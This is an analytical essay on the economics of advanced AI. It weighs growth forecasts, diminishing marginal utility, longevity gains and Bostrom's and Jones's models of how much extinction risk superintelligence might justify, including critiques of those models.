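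The data on automation are a bigger weakness. Jones and Tonetti used an AI research tool, ChatGPT's Deep Research, to list the tasks in each industry and estimate what share of each task machines did in each decade. When they assume that automation went half as fast, their minimum estimate of the machines' lead over people in American business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which would remove most of the basis for the first simulation.

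### Forecasts for the next few years

Most near-term forecasts are modest. Jones and Tonetti report that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade, or under 1 percent in all. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7 percent in all. Trammell and Korinek point out that both studies focus on the production of goods and services. They largely leave out what would happen if AI did the research, so neither is strong evidence against the feedback argument.

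*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios for 2030, in which American GDP is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. It does not estimate how likely each one is. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15 percent a year. The institute that published the paper belongs to Anthropic, which sells AI, though the lowest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate.

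Faster research contributes almost nothing to these results. In all three scenarios it raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, because research also needs physical work that AI can't do. Korinek also co-developed the model that reaches a singularity in six years. The two results differ because the 2030 scenarios leave out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. Korinek and colleagues say their figure for research is probably too low for that reason.

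### Are the weak links too strong?

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept their mathematics but doubt that past automation is a good guide to AI. Coey (2026) notes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that each new idea in their model improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. Real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, because that is most profitable. Jones says similarly in his slides that weak links earn high returns. The Jones and Tonetti model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves everything else. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. But Davidson and colleagues do model different kinds of research separately, and they find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

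A post on the blog Bayesian Investor goes further and predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, which would double output in under three years. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for several more decades, such as rewiring an old building or calming a patient with dementia at night. The post predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. The elasticity would then matter much less, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy supply rather than human labour.

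Trammell and Korinek give a more general reason to expect weak links to disappear. People have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, so once machines have all of them, they can do any job a person can, including jobs nobody has invented yet. Cost would only delay this, because rising wages would eventually make even expensive robots worth buying.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether AI will take over tasks one at a time, as earlier machines did, or nearly all at once when it becomes general enough. The computer data show that cheap computing did not replace the people who used it, but this can't settle the disagreement because a computer in 2000 could not learn its user's job.

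Robots matter a great deal here because AGI, as defined at the start, covers only intellectual work. In the free-tasks calculation, AI that did half of all paid work at no cost would raise output by between a fifth and a half, or by more if the people it replaced found useful work. That gain would be comparable to what information technology has brought so far, but it would happen only once. Explosive growth would require machines that can also do the physical work, or research so productive that it soon leads to such machines.

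### What has happened in 2026

AI can now produce important new ideas in at least some fields. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how AI from OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about what kinds of calculation are too hard for computers even to approximate well. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. This weakens the old concern that even a very good machine might take a very long time to solve the hardest scientific problems.

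But mathematics has unusually few weak links. It needs no laboratories, patients or factories, and computers can check proofs. AI could transform mathematics without any visible effect on GDP, as Jones and Tonetti's model would also predict.

The evidence on choosing experiments is harder for them to explain. Jones gives the example of people still having to decide which hypothesis to test while computers do the calculations. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a skill of this kind in *TasteVal* (October 2026). They gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research and had it design experiments, which a separate coding program ran, and draw conclusions from the results. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each problem, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

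At least in AI research, a task that seemed likely to remain a weak link may not be one. This supports Davidson and colleagues' assumption that AI can take over software research. It does not show that AI could choose experiments equally well in biology, where each one may take months, and it does not change Trammell's limit on parallel work.

Businesses have seen much less change. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent. This fits the weak-links view, since a company that can write software or reports more cheaply still has to find customers and reorganise its work. But the measure is crude, because the effects could be growing while the share of companies reporting any effect stays the same. Competition can also lead companies to pass the gains on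 to customers as lower prices instead of keeping them as profit.

Low profits in 2026 would not rule out rapid growth later. Korinek and colleagues observe that AI has so far had little effect on the labour market as a whole, which could mean either that its effects will stay small or that a much larger change has only just begun. Their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Trammell and Korinek add that an explosion that started with automated research would give little warning in economic statistics.

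The forecasts for 2030 differ enough to be tested against actual growth. Growth would still be close to 2 percent a year in Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, above 6 percent in their second, and 15 percent in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

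## How much extra wealth improves lives

An extra $1,000 a year could transform the life of someone who lives on $2,000, but someone who lives on $200,000 might barely notice it. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, because each extra dollar adds less to people's wellbeing, or utility, the more they consume. So if AI made everyone ten times richer, their lives would improve much less than tenfold.

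The risk-aversion coefficient, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person consumes more. When her consumption doubles, one more dollar is worth half as much to her if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. γ also describes her attitude to gambles. If γ is 1, she would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubles or halves her consumption, and if γ is higher, she would refuse it.

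The standard utility function is

u(c) = ū + c<sup>1−γ</sup> / (1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death, which has a utility of zero.

If γ is above 1, the term after ū is negative and rises towards zero as people get richer. With a γ of 2, it is −1/c, which is −1 at today's consumption, −0.1 at ten times that and −0.01 at a hundred times. Utility therefore approaches ū but never exceeds it, however rich people get. If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit.

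### How close the ceiling is

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates ū from the value of a statistical life. If the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is valued at $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, or about six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000. A year of life today therefore has a utility of 6 in the formula's units. When γ is 2, today's utility equals ū − 1, so ū, the maximum utility, is 7. Infinite wealth would raise the average American's utility from 6 to 7, an increase of about 17 percent.

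The table gives the gain in yearly utility from other increases in consumption.

| Consumption rises | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| 10-fold | 38% | 15% | 8% |
| 55-fold | 67% | 16% | 8% |
| without limit | no ceiling | 17% | 8% |

A 55-fold rise is slightly more than the gap between the United States and the least developed countries today. The gains are small because people who value a year of life at six times what they spend in that year must already get a great deal out of life. If the value of an extra dollar also falls quickly as people get richer, more money can't add much.

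Poorer people would gain far more. With a γ of 2, someone who lives on $10,000 a year has a utility of 3, and reaching today's American average would double it. But utility reaches zero at about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the American average, which implies that anyone living on less would be no worse off dead. Many people do live on less and plainly value their lives, so the calibration is a poor guide to what growth would do for them.

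The benefit of extra wealth has a ceiling only if γ is above 1, and the evidence is close to that threshold. *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting* (Acland and Greenberg, 2023) pools American and British estimates and arrives at 1.6, with a reasonable range of 1.2 to 2.0. *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2018) finds 1.5 and statistically rules out 1. But *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and, after correcting for journals' preference for striking results, finds an average of 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

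In Jones's calibration, infinite wealth increases today's utility by a fraction 1/(6(γ − 1)), which is 83 percent when γ is 1.2, 28 percent when it is 1.6 and 17 percent when it is 2. These estimates all come from people choosing among ordinary incomes, so applying them to people a thousand times richer means extrapolating far beyond the evidence.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (*American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), Jones uses this function to ask how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth.

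In his simplest model, each year of running AI raises all later consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. A year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in it, so the expected loss equals 6 percent of later consumption, which is less than the gain. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume in it. Once it is worth ten times as much, the expected loss matches the gain, and they should switch the AI off.

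How long people should run the AI depends on γ. With a γ of 1, they should run it for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. With a γ of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, which makes them 57 percent richer and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss is 12 percent from the start, and they should never switch the AI on, whatever their γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

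This model also assumes that growth stops when the AI stops running. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, assumes instead that the economy keeps growing by 2 percent a year without AI. For a γ just above 1, this reduces the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

Jones's richer model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. In a more extreme version, the good outcome is that consumption immediately becomes infinite. He calculates the highest extinction risk at which the gamble is still worth taking.

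If AI makes consumption infinite and γ is 2, utility rises to 7 immediately. Without AI, ordinary growth would gradually raise utility from 6 towards 7, and the average over time, with Jones's discounting, is 6.5. Developing AI is worth the risk if the chance of survival times 7 is more than 6.5, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1 percent.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
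|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 2 or 3, infinite consumption justifies hardly more extinction risk than 10 percent growth does. It would justify any risk short of certain extinction if γ were 1 or less, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

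Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar model and get far lower figures when γ is above 1. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, they find an acceptable risk of 45 percent when γ is 1, but only 0.28 percent when it is 1.5 and about 0.001 percent when it is 2. Most of the difference from Jones comes from how they value life. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to make life worth living. When γ is 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's calibration. People pay far less than that for safety, so Jones's figures are better supported.

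Economists estimate γ from how individuals spread their spending over time or deal with financial risk. Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows whether the same number describes how much extinction risk humanity should accept, and this uncertainty affects both papers. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think extinction would be worse, and if they are right, the acceptable risks are lower than those in his table.

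### Why longer life escapes the ceiling

Halving mortality makes the largest change in the table, raising the acceptable risk to between 25 and 30 percent when γ is 2 or 3. In Jones's model, people have a 1 percent chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, so halving that chance doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

The ceiling on how good one year can be doesn't limit the number of years. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, ask whether someone who is getting older and richer would rather have a third car, another television or an extra year of life. The third car adds little because she already has two, while the extra year adds a full year's utility. The richer she is, the more that year is worth to her compared with anything else she could buy.

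When γ is 2, the longer lives from halving mortality add more than four times as much value as infinite wealth. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year for impatience, after allowing for births, and by another 1 percent for mortality. At a total of 2 percent, a steady yearly benefit is worth 50 times its yearly amount, so life without AI is worth 6.5 × 50 = 325. Infinite wealth alone raises this to 7 × 50 = 350. Halving mortality alone, with growth still at 2 percent, raises it to about 438, which would justify a 26 percent risk of extinction even if AI did not raise growth.

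These figures are the same if the calculation counts only people now alive, assuming they discount the future at 1 percent a year and face the same mortality.

Future generations do matter when Jones lowers the discount rate from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, so that the birth rate exceeds the yearly discount for impatience. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't affect mortality, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent for a γ of 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent for a γ of 3. It falls because extinction destroys a more valuable future, while infinite consumption still adds only a little to the value of each year. As the total discount rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk.

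If AI also halves mortality, the result reverses and the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. Including mortality, the total discount rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, so a steady yearly benefit is worth about 180 times its yearly amount without AI and 2,000 times with it.

Much of that jump comes from assuming that birth rates stay the same, because lower mortality then makes the population grow faster forever. Jones also gives an example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. Doubling life expectancy then eventually doubles the population, and someone who holds the total view would accept a risk of up to 50 percent, rather than 91 percent.

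### New goods and a rising ceiling

The ceiling on utility may hold only for goods that people can already buy. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society called the Golden Horde whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would notice that each extra horse adds less utility than the last and conclude that utility has a ceiling. They would be right about the utility from horses, but a middle-class American today is probably better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else, so inventions must have raised the ceiling.

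Even a very large fortune cannot buy what has not been invented. Nathan Rothschild was the richest person in the world in the 1830s, but he died in 1836, at 58, of an infection that $10 worth of antibiotics could probably cure today.

In Trammell's model, the utility from each good has a ceiling and total utility is the sum over all goods, so doubling the number of goods doubles the ceiling on total utility. New goods raise this ceiling only if they differ enough from the old ones. A loaf of bread twice the usual size doesn't raise it, because people could already buy two loaves.

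Trammell finds some support for this in how people save. People accept much lower returns on bonds than on shares to avoid risk, which suggests a high γ. Yet they also save for a future in which they expect to be richer, as if extra consumption would still be worth a lot to them then, which suggests a low γ. Both choices make sense if the future will offer new things to buy. But they also make sense if people develop expensive habits or want to keep up with their neighbours, so they are only indirect evidence for new goods.

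A higher ceiling would greatly change Jones's results. Suppose AI brought infinite consumption and enough new goods to double the ceiling from 7 to 14. With a γ of 2, the acceptable risk would rise from 7.1 percent to about 54 percent (1 − 6.5/14). This assumes the ceiling would stay at 7 without AI, but human inventors would presumably have raised it too.

GDP growth is a poor guide to how much people's lives are improving. In slides for *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) describe an economy that produces only food, with productivity growing by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, where productivity grows by only 1 percent a year. Because people already have plenty of food, they spend a growing share of their income on music, and GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1. Everyone is better off than they would have been without music, although GDP eventually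 ends up far lower. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) argues that technological progress could in principle speed up by orders of magnitude with little change in GDP growth. AI's benefits could therefore be much larger than the growth forecasts suggest, or smaller if fast growth mostly means more of what people already have in abundance.

### Measuring utility by what people pay to stay alive

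Trammell and Jones propose a measure that includes new goods without having to list them. What people will pay to avoid a small risk of death depends on how good they expect the rest of their lives to be and on how much they would miss the money:

value of a statistical life = lifetime utility / utility of one more dollar

This value can rise because life gets better or because dollars matter less. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to tell the two apart. If people could earn 5 percent on their savings but discount the future by only 1 percent, they would save more and more unless they expected a dollar to lose about 4 percent of its value to them each year. It follows that

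growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a statistical life + discount rate − interest rate

Between 1940 and 2024, the American value of a statistical life grew by 6.0 percent a year, and the interest rate averaged 4.7 percent. With a discount rate of 1 percent, these figures imply that lifetime utility grew by 2.3 percent a year, or about sevenfold over the 84 years. Inflation cancels out of this calculation because it raises both the value of a statistical life and the interest rate. If the value of a statistical life rose in proportion to income, lifetime utility rose about fivefold. The conventional method, which puts consumption into a fixed utility function, gives only about a doubling.

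The result depends heavily on the interest rate, because an error of one percentage point compounds to a factor of 2.3 over 84 years. The table uses the version in which the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income.

| Interest rate | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| US Treasury bills | 11.9 |
| Treasury bills + 1 point (baseline) | 5.1 |
| Treasury bills + 2 points | 2.2 |
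| Treasury bills + 3 points | 1.0 |
| Treasury bills + 4 points | 0.4 |

In their baseline, Trammell and Jones add one percentage point to the return on Treasury bills because investors accept a lower return for the convenience of holding them. If two points are added, the measure roughly agrees with the conventional method. If four are added, it implies that Americans' lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940.

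The timing of the gains is also odd. In the sevenfold version, lifetime utility grew by 10 percent a year in the 1940s but shrank by 0.5 percent a year from 1980 to 2024, a fall of about a fifth. If new goods drive utility, then utility should have done much better in the decades that brought personal computers, the internet and mobile phones.

Problems with the data may explain this result. The figures up to 1980 come from one study of how much extra pay men got for dangerous jobs, while the 2024 figure comes from the US Department of Transportation. Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, doubts that combining them reveals much, because different methods give such different values. But he finds rapid growth in the earlier data even under less favourable assumptions. When he leaves out 1940, in case young men then expected to die in the war, and sets the discount rate to zero, lifetime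 utility still more than triples between 1950 and 1980.

People may also pay more for safety for reasons unrelated to better lives, perhaps because fewer of them believe in heaven or because workers used to underestimate how dangerous coal mining was. Trammell treats the result as slight evidence for each of these explanations as well as for faster growth in utility. According to Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, he and Jones call their calculation "just suggestive". The calculation is a good reason to doubt that the ceiling is fixed, but it can't show how far AI would raise it.

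### What is left of "orders of magnitude"

Extra wealth alone almost certainly can't make a year of an average American's life ten times better. With a γ of 2, it can raise the year's utility by at most 17 percent. Even with a γ of 1, where utility has no upper limit, raising it from 6 to 60 would require consumption to grow by a factor of about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

New goods might produce a tenfold rise, but even the sevenfold estimate covers 84 years that brought television, the internet and the widespread use of antibiotics. At that pace, a tenfold rise would take a century, so AI would have to deliver a hundred years of progress in everything that makes life better, not only in biology.

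Diminishing returns also reduce the benefits of other technologies, which changes how AI compares with them. With a γ of 2, doubling consumption is worth about 50 times as much as raising it by 1 percent, and infinite wealth is worth about 100 times as much. These ratios are the same for rich and poor. So AI could be worth about 100 times as much as a technology that adds 1 percent to incomes, even with a fixed ceiling on the benefits of wealth.

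Steam raised British output per worker by about 23 percent over 150 years. With a γ of 2, a technology that raised consumption by 23 percent today would bring almost a fifth of the benefit of infinite wealth. So however much growth AI produced, higher consumption of existing goods could make it worth at most about five times as much as another technology like steam.

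## What longer lives would be worth to people alive now

The case for AGI based on longer lives depends on whether AI can produce a treatment for ageing in time for people now alive, and on how large a risk of dying early they should accept for the chance of a much longer life. It doesn't depend on how much future generations matter, because the treatment would be worth having even if nobody else were ever born.

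### Amodei's forecast for medicine

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei forecasts that AI will compress a century of progress in biology into a much shorter time. He bases this on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of all progress in the field. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei concludes that talent is scarce, and that millions of AI researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

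He is sceptical of a much larger speed-up because cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Clinical trials take years too, but he thinks this is largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which worked very well, in nine months.

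Amodei expects human lifespan to double to about 150 years. He argues that this would continue a trend, since life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. The trend is weak evidence because most of the first doubling came from preventing deaths in childhood, as he acknowledges, which did not require slowing ageing. His evidence from animals is somewhat better. Some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and some turtles live for 200 years. He adds that people who could expect to reach 150 might survive until even better treatments let them live as long as they wanted, though biology may not allow it.

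Drugs to slow ageing are hard to test in trials because ageing takes decades. Amodei guesses that the most important missing tool is a reliable biomarker, such as a blood test that would quickly show whether a drug was working. Drawing on his experience at the drug company Merck, Shaywitz (2026) explains in *AI in Drug R&D* that biomarkers take so long to establish because researchers must observe both the early signal and the later outcome in many patients before they can trust the signal to predict the outcome. For ageing, that outcome may be 30 years away. Researchers could shorten the wait by testing stored blood from people whose later health is already known, but this can't prove that a drug that improves the test result also lengthens life.

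### Medicines developed with AI so far

As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, which the agency should decide on in early 2027. Whether AI discovered it is disputed, since its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

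AI has made the early stages of drug development faster. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes a drug for a lung-scarring disease for which AI chose both the biological target and the molecule. Getting from the target to a candidate drug took 18 months instead of the usual three to four years. In a mid-stage trial, patients' lung capacity improved more at higher doses, but the trial had only 71 patients.

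The later stages are a bigger obstacle. Phase II trials, which test whether a drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients, eliminate about two thirds of the drugs that reach them. In *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), Andreas Bender, Shaywitz and colleagues model equal improvements at each stage of development and find that better success rates around Phase II would help most. Yet much AI work goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because data on binding are plentiful. Databases already list more than a million such biologically active molecules, while only thousands of drugs are on the market. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026), Primack and Rychlewski report that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but very few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase II.

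Some newer work addresses this bottleneck. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans* describes a Stanford project in which AI agents catalogued about 50,000 clinical trials in less than a week. Drugs were 48 percent more likely to reach the market if they targeted genes that are active mainly in one type of cell and work like an on-off switch. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that one start-up's simulations correctly predicted five of six trial results. That is a small sample, and coin tosses would get at least five right about 11 percent of the time. About 12 percent of drug candidates now win approval, so even a 48 percent improvement would leave more than four in five failing.

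None of this is a good test of Amodei's forecast, because the drugs now in late trials came from much weaker systems than the AI he describes, which could do nearly everything a biologist does. But even with stronger AI, researchers would still have to wait to see how patients' diseases progress. According to Fortune (2025), developing a drug usually takes ten years, so a medicine designed today might not reach patients until the mid-2030s.

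### The 97 percent threshold

Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk a treatment for ageing would justify. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence isn't safe either.

In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, or about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

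(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 percent.

The general formula allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length:

x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> × m<sub>1</sub>) / (q<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>0</sub>)

Here m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> are the value of a year of life before and after. If a year of life is worth twice as much after the launch, the threshold rises to 98.6 percent.

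The threshold is much lower if AI adds fewer years. If it raises remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold is 33.3 percent, or 66.7 percent if those years are also twice as good. If people could expect to reach 150, as Amodei forecasts, a 33-year-old would have 117 years left, and the threshold would be 66 percent at today's quality of life. Jones assumed that AI would double life expectancy, discounted the future, and arrived at a threshold of 25 to 30 percent.

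These figures assume that a successful launch is certain to deliver the medicine. If it instead has only a 10 percent chance of leading to 1,400-year lives and otherwise leaves life expectancy at 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the threshold falls to 77 percent. With a 1 percent chance, the threshold falls to 25 percent. A delay lowers the threshold much less. If the treatment is certain to arrive but takes 20 years, the threshold is still about 95 percent.

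### When to launch

People could also wait for AI to become safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year, but everyone has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during each year of waiting. His formula for the best date can be rearranged into a rule about risk, which is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r)

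where r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is 0.105 and the rule gives 0.0243/0.130, or about 19 percent. A risk of 20 percent takes 8 months to fall that far, and a risk of 50 percent takes 9.4 years. If the starting risk is only 5 percent, waiting costs more lives than it saves.

If the risk halves every year, it is worth waiting until it reaches about 3 percent, because each year of waiting makes launching much safer. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the rule is to launch at 69 percent.

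Bostrom then adds three complications, one at a time. The table gives the best waiting time in selected cases, and each column includes the changes from the columns to its left.

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good | Extra years worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
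| 50% | 0% | none | never launch | none | none |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

A 3 percent discount rate makes the largest difference. It reflects pure time preference, which counts a benefit for less only because it comes later. The value of a life in today's years is then one divided by the sum of the death rate and the discount rate. A 1,400-year life is worth 33 years and a 40-year life is worth 18, so the threshold for launching immediately rather than never drops from 97 to 44 percent. Most of the benefit in the original calculation came from years so distant that discounting removes nearly all their value.

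Making life after the launch twice as good raises the threshold again, to 72 percent, and shortens the best delays. Further improvements have less and less effect, because once life after the launch is very attractive, people mainly want to maximise their chance of reaching it, and that can still mean waiting for the risk to fall.

The last column allows for the possibility that an extra decade matters less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Bostrom uses a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26, this time for years of life instead of consumption, and describes that value as typical of estimates in health economics. At that value, a life twice as long is about 1.7 times as good.

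A person with this coefficient is still remarkably willing to gamble. She would accept a 40 percent chance of dying today to double her remaining years. Suppose she would accept only a 10 percent chance, and would make the same trade for each further doubling. Going from 40 to 1,400 years takes about 5.1 doublings, so without discounting she would accept a total risk of up to 1 − 0.9<sup>5.1</sup>, or 42 percent. If she would accept only 1 percent per doubling, the limit would be 5 percent.

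The timing models also overestimate how many people would die during a short delay. Their death rate of 2.5 percent a year would mean about 200 million deaths a year, while Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million, or less than 0.8 percent of the population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so each year of delay would see relatively few of them die at first and more as they age. With today's actual death rate, the rule for a risk that falls by 10 percent a year would be to launch when the risk reaches about 6 percent, not 19 percent. Someone who started with a risk of 20 percent should then wait several years instead of 8 months.

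The best launch date also differs between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose, and many have less time to wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch. Someone who thinks that 70 years is a full life and that further years add little should prefer a later launch, because a failed one would deprive the young of years that the old have already had. Bostrom rejects this view, which he attributes to the poor health that now comes with old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health.

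### A short pause once AGI exists

Safety research may speed up when researchers can study a finished AGI instead of guessing what it will be like. In Bostrom's model, the risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years and 25 percent a year for the next year. Together these nearly halve the risk, and progress slows after that.

Bostrom models a case in which AGI is five years away and the risk from it falls by 5 percent a year until then. The best pause after AGI arrives is about 4 months if the risk today is 5 percent, 9 months if it is 20 percent, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent and 2.2 years if it is 80 percent. If developers could also choose when AGI arrived, the best plan for a risk of 20 or 50 percent would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

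The argument for pausing late is sensible, but the precise lengths of the pauses come from his assumptions. Many of the best pauses in his results last exactly 0.3 or 1.3 years, the points at which he assumes progress slows. The advice to hurry also depends on his assumption that the burst of safety progress would be just as large if AGI arrived five years sooner, with less time to prepare.

A fixed pause is also worse than one that responds to evidence. Bostrom adds safety tests that an AI fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In the same five-year example, but with the starting risk unknown, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. The tests help only if the people in charge act on the results.

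Developers may be unable to pause for that long. Bostrom estimates that the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so a pause of more than a year would require an agreement between companies or action by governments. He warns that such measures could push development to less careful countries, or let computing power accumulate during the pause and make later progress more sudden. A temporary ban could also become permanent.

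### Is extinction just many deaths?

Like Jones, Bostrom treats the death of everyone as the sum of individual deaths. In a footnote, he says that x, the chance of extinction, can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. By this measure, a 97 percent chance of extinction is no worse than killing 97 out of every 100 people to give the other three very long lives. Few people would accept that trade, and extinction seems even worse because it would leave nobody to have children and rebuild.

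One reply is that deliberately killing people by lottery is morally different from allowing a technology with the same expected number of deaths. That difference may make the lottery more repugnant, but it doesn't show that extinction is no worse than the same number of separate deaths.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the model leaves out most of what people want. It includes the length and quality of their own lives but not their wish for humanity to continue. He guesses that the average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse a thousand-year life would justify, would react with disbelief rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. His guess is plausible, though he cites no survey.

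Bostrom does discuss love for family members, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel out, since grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren might want an earlier one to save their grandparents. This doesn't answer Haggstrom, because the wish for humanity to have a future is a reason to launch later, and no comparable wish offsets it. A failed launch could kill everyone, whereas a patient who dies in surgery is survived by her children and her country.

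The stronger this wish is, the more it lowers the threshold, and discounting increases the effect. Suppose a woman values humanity's survival as much as the rest of her own life, and believes that humanity will survive if nobody launches superintelligence. Her threshold falls only from 97 to 94 percent without discounting, but from 44 to 28 percent with a 3 percent discount rate. If she values humanity's survival ten times as much as the rest of her life, the threshold is 76 percent without discounting and 7 percent with it. So someone who cares mostly about people now alive could still reject most of the risks that are acceptable under the basic model.

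Surgery also requires the patient's consent, and Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for not mentioning it. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The model adds up everyone's gains and losses as if one patient were deciding for herself, but in practice a few companies or governments would decide for billions of people, many of whom might refuse.

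The model assumes that failure means immediate death for everyone, which could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, in which case the tolerable chance of misalignment is higher than the tolerable chance of extinction. But it might also create lives worse than death, for example under a permanent tyranny, and the model doesn't include that possibility.

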